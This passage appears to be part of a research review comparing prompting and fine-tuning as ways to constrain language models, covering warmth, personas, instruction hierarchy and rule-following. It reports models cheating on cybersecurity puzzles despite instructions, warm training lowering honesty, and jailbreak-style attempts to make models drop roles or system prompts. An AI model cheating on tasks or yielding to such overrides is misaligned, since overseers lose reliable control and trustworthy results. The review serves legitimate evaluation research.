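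Ibrahim and colleagues checked two other explanations for the errors. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average loss only from 7.43 points to 6.99. To test whether any training on these conversations would raise errors, they trained three of the models on cold replies, which were direct, concise and free of emotion. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. According to the preprint, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had introduced factual errors, the cold models should have learned them too, so such errors are an unlikely cause.

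The same three models, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, also answered the questions with a system prompt asking for warmth. They again lost accuracy, but less than after training and less consistently. The largest losses were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, both when the user stated a wrong belief. So in the study with the largest models, training for warmth reduced accuracy more than prompting for it did. But the prompt may have changed the models' tone less than training did, which could explain the smaller loss.

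### Adding a neutral control

The cold replies also teach a tone, so they are not a neutral control. Suppose training on these conversations adds 7 points of error regardless of tone, and learning to answer directly removes 7. The cold model would then match the original, and the warm model's loss would be mistaken for an effect of warmth.

Shi and colleagues supplied the missing control by training versions of their models on unaltered replies. The three models, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, each have 8 billion weights. They also trained a third version of each model on replies whose tone varied by topic. Those replies were direct on factual questions, firm when the user was wrong, professional on high-stakes subjects and warm only when the user needed support. The table averages the scores of the three models. The last test, MASK, uses prompts that pressure a model to assert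 something false, such as a request for an article proving that the moon landing was staged.

| Test (average score, %) | Before training | Replies not rewritten | Warm replies | Tone varied by topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 76 | 69 | 71 | 71 |
| TriviaQA | 56 | 49 | 50 | 48 |
| MedQA | 64 | 59 | 59 | 60 |
| GSM8K | 68 | 55 | 60 | 62 |
| MASK | 50 | 46 | 55 | 70 |

Training on the unaltered replies did at least as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the training data, which is long chats, and the tests, which are mostly single questions. On the first three tests, which Ibrahim and colleagues also used, the average effect of warmth itself was about zero, though the results varied. On TriviaQA, the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 scored 4 points below the neutral ones, while the warm DeepSeek model scored 9 points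 above.

The exception is MASK, where the version with uniformly warm replies was less honest than the version with varied tone in all three models, by 28 points for Llama, 3 for Qwen3 and 15 for DeepSeek. Both versions had rewritten replies, so rewriting alone can't explain the difference. But the varied replies included firm corrections of mistaken users, so the gap may come from firmness improving honesty rather than warmth reducing it.

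### What the control refutes

The neutral control shows that a drop in accuracy after warmth training isn't necessarily all due to warmth. But for three reasons, it doesn't show that training in general caused the errors Ibrahim and colleagues found.

Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models much more lightly, with two passes over 1,617 conversations, or about 3,200 training examples. Shi and colleagues made one pass over 15,870 conversations at twice the learning rate. This heavier training clearly did broad damage to some models, even in mathematics, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' models kept their mathematics scores. General tests show so little damage to those models that it is hard to attribute their 7-point loss on factual questions entirely to it.

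The tests also differed in format. Ibrahim and colleagues let the models answer in conversation, where a warm model can soften a correction or go along with a mistake. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, where the model only has to pick an option. Ibrahim and colleagues' models hardly changed on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice. The neutral control may therefore have shown no loss of accuracy from warmth partly because warmth has little effect on multiple-choice scores.

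Finally, the sycophancy test in the later study describes a user who holds a particular view, then asks for opinions on politics, philosophy and language research. It could have detected only a small increase in sycophancy, because the three models already chose the user's view in 94% to 96% of cases before any training.

To settle the question, someone would have to train the larger models on the same 1,617 conversations with the replies unaltered, then test them in open conversation. The most likely reading for now is that warmth itself hurts performance somewhat when users are sad or mistaken, and that an unknown part of the 7.43-point average comes from the training process rather than from warmth.

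### Matching the data to the task

If mismatched data causes the damage, better-matched data should prevent it. Shi and colleagues collected 4,803 requests in mathematics, logic, law, medicine, safety and emotional support, and had GPT-4o write a warm reply to each. After training on these replies, none of the three models lost more than 6 points on any test except MASK. DeepSeek's mathematics score, which had fallen sharply after training on the chats, did not change with these replies.

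This result is encouraging for developers, but it is weaker evidence about warmth than it seems. The experiment had no neutral version, used less than a third as much data, and included practice problems from several of the same sources as the tests. Practice can't fully explain the result, since scores also held up on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, where the models had no such practice. More seriously, the training hardly made the models warmer. On a test that rates the empathy of counseling replies from 1 to 5, Llama gained 0.14, DeepSeek gained 0.09 and Qwen3 lost 0.39. The warm chats had raised Llama's rating by 0.81 and DeepSeek's by 0.94. Other empathy measures that Shi and colleagues developed generally favored the warm versions, though often by small amounts.

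Honesty on MASK still fell in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. For each model, a version trained on the same requests but with the tone varied by topic was again more honest than the uniformly warm one. The test has only 125 questions, so the smaller differences could be chance, but the uniformly warm version was less honest in all six comparisons across the two datasets.

Emotional messages didn't cause the extra trouble that Ibrahim and colleagues had found. When Shi and colleagues added an emotional sentence, such as a cry of despair, to each question, Llama's accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29% before training, but only from 53% to 49% after warm training on the matched data. The untrained model sometimes pointed people to crisis services instead of answering. However, the trained model had barely become warmer, so this is a poor test of whether warmth makes a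 model more sensitive to emotion.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, rewarding mainly empathy. The empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92. TriviaQA fell from 35% to 29% and MASK from 26% to 20%, while scores on mathematics and misconceptions stayed the same. This was a single training run without a neutral control, so it only hints that rewarding empathy can reduce factual recall and honesty.

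### Warmth in the prompt

Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, including the warmth prompt that Ibrahim and colleagues used. GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score fell steadily as the prompts became warmer, from 91.5% with a prompt for direct, concise answers to 84.6% with the warmth prompt. Its TriviaQA score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%, but this test required an exact match, so it may have rejected correct answers in friendlier wording.

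Llama's results were much more erratic. Because the same researchers also trained this model, we can compare the two methods on the same tests.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Concise prompt, no training | Warmth prompt | Trained on warm chats | Trained on warm, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics (%) | 39 | 65 | 41 | 38 |
| Medical reasoning (%) | 43 | 22 | 41 | 47 |
| MedQA (%) | 55–59 | 43 | 56 | 59 |
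| TruthfulQA (%) | 74 | 58 | 65 | 74 |
| TriviaQA (%) | 66 | 69 | 60 | 66 |
| MASK, honesty (%) | 50 | 38 | 42 | 27 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 3.5 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

The warmth prompt raised the mathematics score by 26 points and halved the medical one. Shi and colleagues suggest that the long prompt helped Llama organize its reasoning. The baseline prompt probably matters more. It already constrains the model to direct and concise answers, and the sample mathematics problem also specifies JSON containing only the final number. Llama solved 39% of the problems under these constraints, about half its score in Verma's free-text test. The warmth prompt may have led it to write out more of its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's programming score similarly rose from 68.7% with the concise prompt to 83.7% with a moderately warm one.

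The results don't explain the medical loss as clearly. The model may have offered comfort instead of a diagnosis, as it sometimes did when the user's message was emotional, but that is a guess.

Prompting reduced Llama's accuracy more than training did in medicine and on common misconceptions. It also made the model warmer than either kind of training did. The version trained on matched data lost the least accuracy and gained the least warmth. We therefore can't tell from the table which method reduces accuracy less for a given gain in warmth.

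The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With a prompt that ranked accuracy first and warmth second, Llama scored 3.8 for empathy, 47% in medical reasoning, 80% on TruthfulQA and 85% on MASK, all higher than with the concise prompt. The same prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score by 3 points and made it only slightly more empathetic. Another prompt told the model to be warm only on emotional topics and not to add "unnecessary warmth". It kept GPT-4o-mini's mathematics score at 90.4% but made its counseling replies less empathetic than those from the concise prompt. A developer can avoid most of the loss by asking for less warmth, but the replies may then not be very warm.

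### Emotions at equal strength

Banayeeanzade and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring both how strongly each method changed the model's behavior and how much the writing suffered. They tried to make Llama 3.1 8B express particular emotions, such as joy, guilt or anger. GPT-4o judged which emotion each open-ended answer conveyed and rated the writing from 1 to 5. They also had Llama choose its current emotion from a list.

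| Method | Intended emotion in open answers (%) | Intended emotion chosen from list (%) | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Simple prompt | 74.6 | 100 | 4.9 | 4.6 |
| Prompt with examples, high intensity | 87.3 | 100 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| SFT | 73.5 | 46.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8 | 34.0 | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The simple prompt and SFT produced the intended emotion about equally often in open answers, but the prompt lowered coherence by 0.1 and SFT by 0.4. The prompt with examples had the same coherence as SFT but a much higher success rate. DPO did worse than both on every measure. Activation steering reached a success rate of 92.4%, but only at a strength that made the text nearly incoherent. The researchers found the same general pattern in Llama 3.1 70B and two models with 4 billion parameters.

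This is good evidence that prompting for an emotion harms a model's capabilities less than training for it, with two reservations. The SFT examples were everyday sentences restated with feeling rather than answers to questions, so some of the lost coherence may come from training on that kind of text, and there was no neutral control to check this. Coherence also doesn't measure accuracy, since a model can write a coherent answer that is wrong.

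SFT allowed somewhat finer control than prompting. More training made the emotion gradually stronger, whereas prompts with words such as "slightly" or "intensely" changed it only a little. Training for personality traits affected questionnaire answers more than behavior. For example, models trained to be extraverted did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire, but their answers to realistic situations and their writing style changed less.

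The effects of emotion on reliability resemble those of warmth. Steering Llama's activations toward joy or anger made it less likely to correct a false claim in the user's question. Inducing joy, by either steering or prompting, also made the model easier to jailbreak.

### Expert personas

Developers often begin a prompt by telling the model that it is an expert, such as an experienced programmer, hoping for better answers. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested eight expert personas and four others, including a "safety monitor". With expert prompts, a judge model rated answers higher for extracting information and explaining science, where structure and presentation count, but lower for programming and slightly lower for mathematics. For example, Mistral 7B correctly answered a question about the probability that two dice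 add up to at least 3 when it had no persona. When told it was a mathematics expert, its answer gave nine combinations that add up to less than 3, when there is only one.

To compare prompting with training, Hu and colleagues had each model answer questions with and without a persona prompt, then choose the better answer. They trained a LoRA adapter on the winning persona answers so that the model would reproduce them without the prompt, much as Maiya and colleagues used prompted answers to train their characters. The table shows three of the five models. The other two, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, refused almost no harmful requests under any method.

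| Model | MMLU, original (%) | MMLU, prompted (%) | MMLU, trained (%) | Refusals, original (%) | Refusals, prompted (%) | Refusals, trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 85.5 | 87.4 | 84.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 67.4 | 60.3 | 67.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 68.4 | 52.9 | 62.0 | 51.4 |

Persona prompts made all three models refuse more harmful requests and answer fewer knowledge questions correctly. Both effects were smallest in Mistral and largest in Llama. Hu and colleagues attribute this to how thoroughly developers had tuned the models to obey system prompts. Mistral was tuned the least and Llama the most. They suggest that a persona shifts a model tuned this way toward following instructions and away from recalling facts. Their explanation fits the three models in the table, but one of the DeepSeek models lost 18 points on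 MMLU, so obedience to system prompts can't be the only factor.

Llama's 22-point drop probably came from the form of its answers rather than a loss of knowledge. Its social science score fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The model must often have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read, perhaps because it wrote an expert's explanation instead of a letter. Removing its default system prompt without adding a persona also lowered its MMLU score by 4.4 points. With twelve personas applied regardless of subject, Llama averaged 49.1%, so the drop doesn't depend on matching the expert to the subject.

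Training does not appear to reduce Llama's or Mistral's capabilities, but it also changed little. Neither model refused more harmful requests afterwards, and Llama's average rating for writing and other open-ended tasks only rose from 7.23 to 7.25 out of 10. Training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score by more than the prompt did and did not increase its refusals.

Hu and colleagues' solution, PRISM, adds a small classifier that turns the adapter on only for requests where a persona is likely to help. With PRISM, Qwen2.5-7B kept its MMLU score, and its refusal rate rose to 63.7%, an increase about half as large as the one from prompting. Llama also kept its MMLU score, and its open-ended ratings improved to 7.76, but its refusal rate didn't change. This works for a persona that is useful only some of the time, but a company that wants the same tone in every reply can't switch it off whenever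 it might reduce accuracy.

### A conversational tone for voice assistants

In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, a study from the company Restack, Marquardt and Brule (2025) found that training worked better than prompting for getting short, spoken-style answers from a voice assistant. A Llama model with 1 billion weights rarely produced this style when a system prompt asked for it. After training on just 100 examples, more than 90% of its answers had the style in most versions of the experiment. Training also beat prompting for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini.

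However, the definition of "conversational" gave training a large advantage. An answer qualified if it scored at least 60 on the Flesch reading-ease formula, which gives higher scores for short words and sentences. The researchers had used the same formula to choose the training examples, keeping only those that scored 75 or more. Training therefore taught the models exactly what the test measured, while the prompted models were told to use a natural tone. The study also provides little evidence about whether capabilities declined. The researchers checked content by measuring how similar each answer was in meaning to a reference answer. Similarity rose after training, but an answer with the wrong date could still score highly.

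### Costs side by side

Neither method causes less capability loss in every study. The loss seems to depend more on how strongly the model's behavior changes than on whether a prompt or training changes it. The warmth prompt that hurt Llama's medical reasoning also made it the warmest, and the persona training that didn't harm Llama's capabilities had little effect on its behavior. Only Banayeeanzade and colleagues' comparison of a simple prompt with SFT comes close to matching how strongly the two methods change behavior, and it favors prompting. The largest models in these studies are Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o, both far behind the current frontier.

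| Study | Constraint | Models | Cost of prompting | Cost of training | Neutral control for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warmth | Five trained, from 8B to GPT-4o; three prompted | Smaller and less consistent than training; up to 14 points | 7.4 points more errors on average | No, a cold tone instead |
| Shi and colleagues, chat data | Warmth | Three 8B models trained; Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini prompted | Mathematics: −7 points for GPT-4o-mini, +26 for Llama; medical reasoning: +2 and −22 | About 5 to 7 points on three factual tests, no more than the control | Yes |
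| Shi and colleagues, matched data | Warmth | Three 8B models | As above | 9 to 23 points of honesty; at most 6 points elsewhere | No |
| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Emotion | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 of coherence (simple prompt) | 0.4 of coherence (SFT), 0.9 (DPO) | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Expert persona | Five models of 7B to 8B | 1 to 22 points on MMLU | 0 to 4 points on MMLU | No |
| Marquardt and Brule | Conversational tone | Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini | Accuracy not measured | Accuracy not measured; similarity to reference answers rose | No |

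## Which constraint holds better under pressure?

Most users in these experiments did not object to the constraint. In deployment, a user may ask for the opposite, a conversation may run to dozens of turns, a prompt may contain more rules than the model can track, or someone may deliberately try to make the model break a rule. A model can follow a constraint under one of these pressures and break it under another. None of these pressures changes the model's weights, so removing a constraint by further training is a separate matter.

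### Asking a model to drop its role

In November 2025, Maiya and colleagues published the most direct comparison of an instructed and a trained constraint under pressure. They tested eleven personas on three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas included a sarcastic one, an over-apologetic one, a loving one and a "misaligned" one that hides harm in helpful-sounding advice. They described each persona in a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the in-character answers for DPO.

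In a second stage, the small model wrote its own training data in character, producing 10,000 answers to prompts about itself, such as a request for a long biography, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on these texts, which contain details missing from the constitution. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant, for example, wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

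To test how well the personas held, each model answered 500 prompts, then answered them again with eight different instructions to drop its persona. A small classifier predicted which of the eleven personas had produced each answer. Models that had the persona only in their system prompt often reverted to an ordinary assistant's tone. Activation steering maintained the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The trained models stayed in character most reliably on average, and the second stage of training made them more reliable.

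One of the eight instructions is to ignore role-play and respond as the model's real self. This contradicts a prompted model's system prompt, but a trained model can obey it and stay sarcastic, because sarcasm is now its default. The test shows that training changed this default, which is what Maiya and colleagues wanted to find out. It is weaker evidence that a user would struggle to make the trained model stop being sarcastic, which a plain request for a serious answer would test better.

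They also tested whether a model returns to its persona after an answer that lacks it. The original model wrote the first reply, and the trained model continued after the user said "Tell me more". On a scale where 1 means the classifier always recognizes the persona, models with only the first stage of training scored 0.79 (Llama), 0.66 (Qwen) and 0.84 (Gemma). With both stages, they scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.95. The test was not run on prompted models.

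A judge model then compared pairs of in-character answers and picked the more coherent one. It picked the trained version over the prompted one in 89% of pairs for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma, though Gemma's margin of error includes a tie. Prompted Llama and Qwen tended to overact. However, the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also written the training answers, so its choices may have been biased toward its own style. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found instead that a simple prompt reduced coherence less than training did. They trained on everyday sentences restated with feeling, while Maiya and colleagues trained on full answers to questions, which may explain the difference.

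### What the personas did to test scores

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard tests on three of the eleven personas. The "flourishing" persona tells hard truths and puts humanity's well-being first. Two of the tests, WinoGrande and ARC Challenge, are new to this report. WinoGrande measures whether a model can identify which noun a pronoun refers to, and ARC Challenge consists of school science questions.

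| Model and persona (%) | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
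| Loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, original | 43.9 | 61.2 | 50.1 | 59.0 | 60.6 |
| Flourishing | 44.5 | 62.7 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 59.5 |
| Loving | 46.6 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Misaligned | 35.8 | 61.8 | 53.8 | 49.3 | 56.8 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training doesn't reduce capability, except for the misaligned persona, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. For the two benign personas, loving and flourishing, 24 of the 30 scores moved by less than 3.5 points. But Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving persona and 47.9% with the flourishing one, both drops of more than four standard errors. Warmth alone can't explain this, because the flourishing persona is the candid one and lost almost as much. The same two Qwen models gained over 10 points on WinoGrande,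 which tests pronoun resolution. A loving manner is unlikely to improve that skill, so training may have changed how Qwen responds to the test format as well as what it gets right. Llama's flourishing persona lost a little on all five tests, 2.4 points on average.

The tests are also poorly suited to finding this kind of damage because the model doesn't write anything. The scoring program only compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so it would miss a written answer that flattery or a joke had made worse. Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models kept most of their MMLU scores but made more mistakes in conversation. Maiya and colleagues also had no neutral control, and they did not include the flattering persona among the three they tested. Most importantly, they did not give the prompted models the same tests, so their study can't show whether prompting or training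 reduces ability more.

### When the user contradicts the system prompt

An instructed constraint holds only if the model gives the system prompt priority over the user's messages, which models learn imperfectly in training. In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured how reliably models follow this priority, using 14 system prompts adapted from real assistants in OpenAI's GPT Store and on HuggingChat. One prompt restricts the assistant to sales emails, and a user asks it to email Apple's chief executive for help canceling a TV subscription.

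Their tests include 239 handwritten requests that either fit the system prompt or conflict with it, and 504 "distractors" that place examples of an unrelated task, such as translation, before the request. They also used TensorTrust, a collection of attacks from an online game in which players try to get past a model guarding an access code.

| Model | Handwritten requests (%) | Distractors (%) | TensorTrust (%) |
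|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.3 | 54.6 | 85.6 |
| o3-mini | 83.3 | 81.5 | 84.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3 | 61.9 | 55.5 |
| after SFT | 50.6 | 29.2 | 77.1 |
| after DPO | 72.0 | 83.3 | 46.9 |
| after SFT and DPO | 66.9 | 81.0 | 78.5 |

The Llama results show how much the kind of pressure matters. SFT, on data that included attacks, made the model better at resisting attacks but much easier to distract. DPO rewarded answers from GPT-4o over answers from a weaker model that often ignored the system prompt. It greatly improved the model's behavior with distractors and conflicting requests, but made it more vulnerable to attacks. Only the combination helped on all three tests. (Amplifying the system prompt during decoding also helped the original model.)

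Newer models do better. GPT-5-Mini scored 82% on the handwritten requests and 88% on the distractors when OpenAI tested it in 2026. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 499 cases in which the user asks for something the system prompt forbids. The models kept to the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average, compared with 96.6% when the user's request was compatible with it. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 93.1%, and the open-weight Qwen3 235B 60.4%.

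Compliance also depended on the rule. Models followed rules about permitted topics and opinions 93.8% of the time and rules about format and wording 84.5% of the time, but obeyed a ban on using any tools only 53.2% of the time. Compliance may also depend on where a conflicting instruction appears. Grok 4.20 followed the system prompt over 92.7% of conflicting user requests, but resisted only 61.2% of conflicting instructions hidden in tool output, such as a web page it had been asked to read. Every case had a single user message, so these figures don't cover users who keep insisting.

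*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found that models differ in whether they follow the system prompt or the user when the two conflict. Of the eight models tested, some tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for others the source of the instruction made no difference. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, but changing its internal signals raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13% to 53%. The model could therefore follow many of the rules it had not been following, although this experiment covered only four conflicts about format, wording and style.

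### Training a model to rank its instructions

Some developers combine the two methods by training the model to give priority to the system prompt and obey whatever rules it contains. They can then still change the rules in minutes by editing the prompt.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's version. It ranks the system message first, then the developer's message, then the user's, then the output of tools. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set that the message at level i would accept. Working down from the top:

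Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any response is left, otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

For example, if the system message requires JSON and the user wants a recipe, the model can satisfy both by writing the recipe in JSON. If the user asks for plain prose, the two instructions conflict, and the model ignores the user's request.

OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to do this with RL. Each task had a simple rule, such as including a certain word or keeping a number secret, so that failures would come from ranking instructions badly rather than from the task being hard. A second model wrote messages designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the rule, tested them and revised them, and a program checked whether GPT-5-Mini had followed the rule. Other tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing these counted as failure so that a model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

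Across 16 tests, training raised the share of rules the model kept from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model's replies, that share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe behavior fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the model was no less helpful. The score for conflicts between the system message and the developer's message stayed at 86%.

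GPT-5-Mini's scores in science and mathematics didn't fall. But its win rate against the older o1 model on realistic chat requests dropped from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how much users would like its style dropped from 0.46 to 0.40. Guo and colleagues had mixed in other tasks, such as writing and tool use, to protect its abilities. They had no neutral control, so the loss may come from the additional training in general rather than from learning the ranking.

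*Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains reasoning models on pairs of examples in which the user's request fits the system prompt in one and conflicts with it in the other. The system prompt used in training also tells the model to think about how the two messages relate, so even here the obedience comes partly from instruction.

A simpler alternative is to state the ranking in the prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that in earlier experiments this helped little when instructions conflicted. Yet McCauley and colleagues raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2% on a matched set of requests by wording the rule more firmly, such as by telling the model to ignore attempts to override it. With a general ranking, the model has to work out that a conflict exists, whereas the firmer wording specifies what to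 do when someone challenges this particular rule. The newer models may also have had training that makes such wording more effective. Compliance fell to 85.0% when the prompt also prescribed the exact refusal, but the model then had to produce that refusal to pass, so it may have followed the rule itself just as often.

### Too many rules at once

A rule can also fail when nothing opposes it, because the prompt contains many others. The real system prompts that Mu and colleagues collected averaged 5.1 rules each. When they added conditional rules to the prompt of an adventure game, models' success rates fell toward zero as the number of these rules rose from 1 to 20, although no rule conflicted with another.

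Two studies from August 2026 measured the decline in more detail. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between 1 and 12 constraints on a short text, and had programs check each one. Combinations that no text could satisfy were left out of the main results. For k constraints, the share of individual constraints that the models met was close to:

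72.0% × 0.922^(k−1)

With eight constraints, the models met each one about 41% of the time, but met all eight in only 5.7% of texts. Failures were nearly independent of each other, so they multiply. A model that meets each constraint 90% of the time will meet all eight only 43% of the time. (Multiplying the 41% average in the same way would give less than 0.1%. A few strong models probably account for most of the successes.)

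GPT-5.5 was the best of the 15 models, and its success rate fell below half at seven constraints. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, Gemini 3.1 Pro at four, and the other twelve at three or fewer. These limits don't carry over directly to ordinary prompts, because many of the constraints were unusually hard, such as writing an exact number of words or avoiding a common letter. The models failed 29% of the time even with a single constraint. Some failures may also have little to do with the constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro met 22.4% of individual constraints and 22.4% of complete sets, which suggests that it often met either all of them or none, as it would if many of its answers were unfinished or unreadable.

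*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) used rules closer to those in commercial prompts, such as valid JSON, a word limit or a summary line. With one rule, all three models complied about 96% of the time. With twenty rules, the share they followed fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

Part of this fall was unavoidable, because Anand and Chattaraj drew the rules at random without removing contradictions. One rule requires at most 50 words and another at least 150. A stack of 20 rules drawn from their 22 contains both about 82% of the time. The rule requiring JSON conflicts with nine others, so a model that obeys it may have to break all nine. About 12% of the compatible pairs also failed more often than expected. Vasileva found almost no interference between constraints, perhaps because that study used different rules and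 screened out incompatible ones.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote the list of rules as an organized checklist showing which rule takes priority in a conflict, GPT-5-mini followed 11 percentage points more of the rules and Gemini followed 3 points more. Sonnet itself did no better. In Vasileva's tests, planning before writing had no effect, and letting the model correct itself or try five times let it handle only one or two more constraints.

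Neither study trained a model to follow any of its constraints. Training some of them in would shorten the list in the prompt, but it is unknown whether a model can follow many trained constraints at once more reliably than many instructed ones.

### Long conversations

Instructed constraints tend to weaken as a conversation goes on. A 2024 experiment cited in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that Llama 2 70B had drifted significantly from its assigned role within eight rounds of talking to itself. *SEQUOR* (2026) followed newer models over 50 turns, and adherence fell even when the user set just one constraint at the start. When users added or replaced constraints, adherence fell by an average of 27% between the first turn and the last. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model tested, also got significantly worse.

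The usual explanation for drift, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is that the system prompt receives less of the model's attention as it becomes a smaller part of a growing text. A second possibility is that the model imitates its own earlier replies, so one lapse makes the next more likely. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, supports the second explanation. Models in that test followed instructions as well or better in longer conversations, but the earlier replies were supplied by the researchers and already obeyed the instructions. If length alone caused drift, those models should also have followed instructions less well as conversations grew. Mu and colleagues also found that unrelated examples were more distracting when spread over several turns than when contained in one message.

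Trained behavior drifts as well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal signals of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which had only the default assistant persona from their post-training. The signals often moved away from that persona in conversations about therapy and philosophy but stayed stable in conversations about code. This measures the models' internal state, so it doesn't show how much their answers changed.

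Only *Point of Order* (2025) compares the two methods over long conversations. It simulates public meetings, with models playing the participants, and measures how recognizable each speaker remains. Between early and late turns, this score changed on average by 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned version was steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons, a result that would occur by chance about 12% of the time if the methods were equally steady. The simulated meetings also resembled the training data more as they went on, which gave the fine-tuned models an advantage they might not have in other conversations.

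### An instruction not to cheat

A task can put pressure on a model to break a rule when breaking it is the easiest way to succeed. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles. The models could cheat by looking up published solutions online or by searching their own test environment for the answer. Each model attempted every puzzle under three conditions: no instruction about cheating, a plain instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, and a severe instruction that listed the forbidden actions and warned that cheating would mean failure.

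| Average across models (%) | No instruction | Plain instruction | Severe instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles on which the model tried to cheat | 33.0 | 18.6 | 8.5 |
| Puzzles solved without cheating | 26.1 | 36.0 | 34.4 |

The severe instruction reduced cheating by about three quarters. Honest solutions became more common, but this doesn't mean the instruction made the models more capable. When a model looks up the answer, we can't tell whether it could have solved the puzzle alone, so the first column understates what the models could do. The number of puzzles passed, honestly or not, fell from 210 to 185.

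Models responded very differently to the instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65% of puzzles without an instruction, 9% with the plain one and none with the severe one. Grok 4.20 fell only from 52% to 44% with the severe instruction, and Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17% throughout. Eight models passed at least one puzzle by cheating despite the severe instruction. In seven cases across all the models, the model referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. Cases of looking up solutions fell from 161 to 25, while cases of searching the test environment rose from 15 to 20.

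A firmer instruction may also reduce the number of puzzles a model solves honestly. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 honestly with the plain instruction but only 14 with the severe one. Each model attempted each puzzle once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two identical runs can differ by about four puzzles. The gap of six is larger, but with 22 models, one such gap could still be chance. The study also didn't test a version of any model trained specifically not to cheat, so it can't show whether training would have prevented cheating better than an instruction.

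### Trained ethics under persona pressure

A trained constraint can still break under pressure. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) used RL to train three open-weight models to behave ethically in a repeated game where each player can cooperate or betray the other. In one version, part of the reward was Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for the quality of the model's moral reasoning. Singh then gave the models 30 moral dilemmas, such as whether a pharmacist should serve a poor family or a rich customer, and inserted personas meant to override their ethics. Some personas relied on arguments or claims of authority, and one told the model to play a ruthless character from a television series. The table gives the average harmfulness of the models' choices from 0 to 1, where lower is more ethical.

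| Model | No persona | Average of five personas | Fictional character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B, original | 0.048 | 0.210 | 0.265 |
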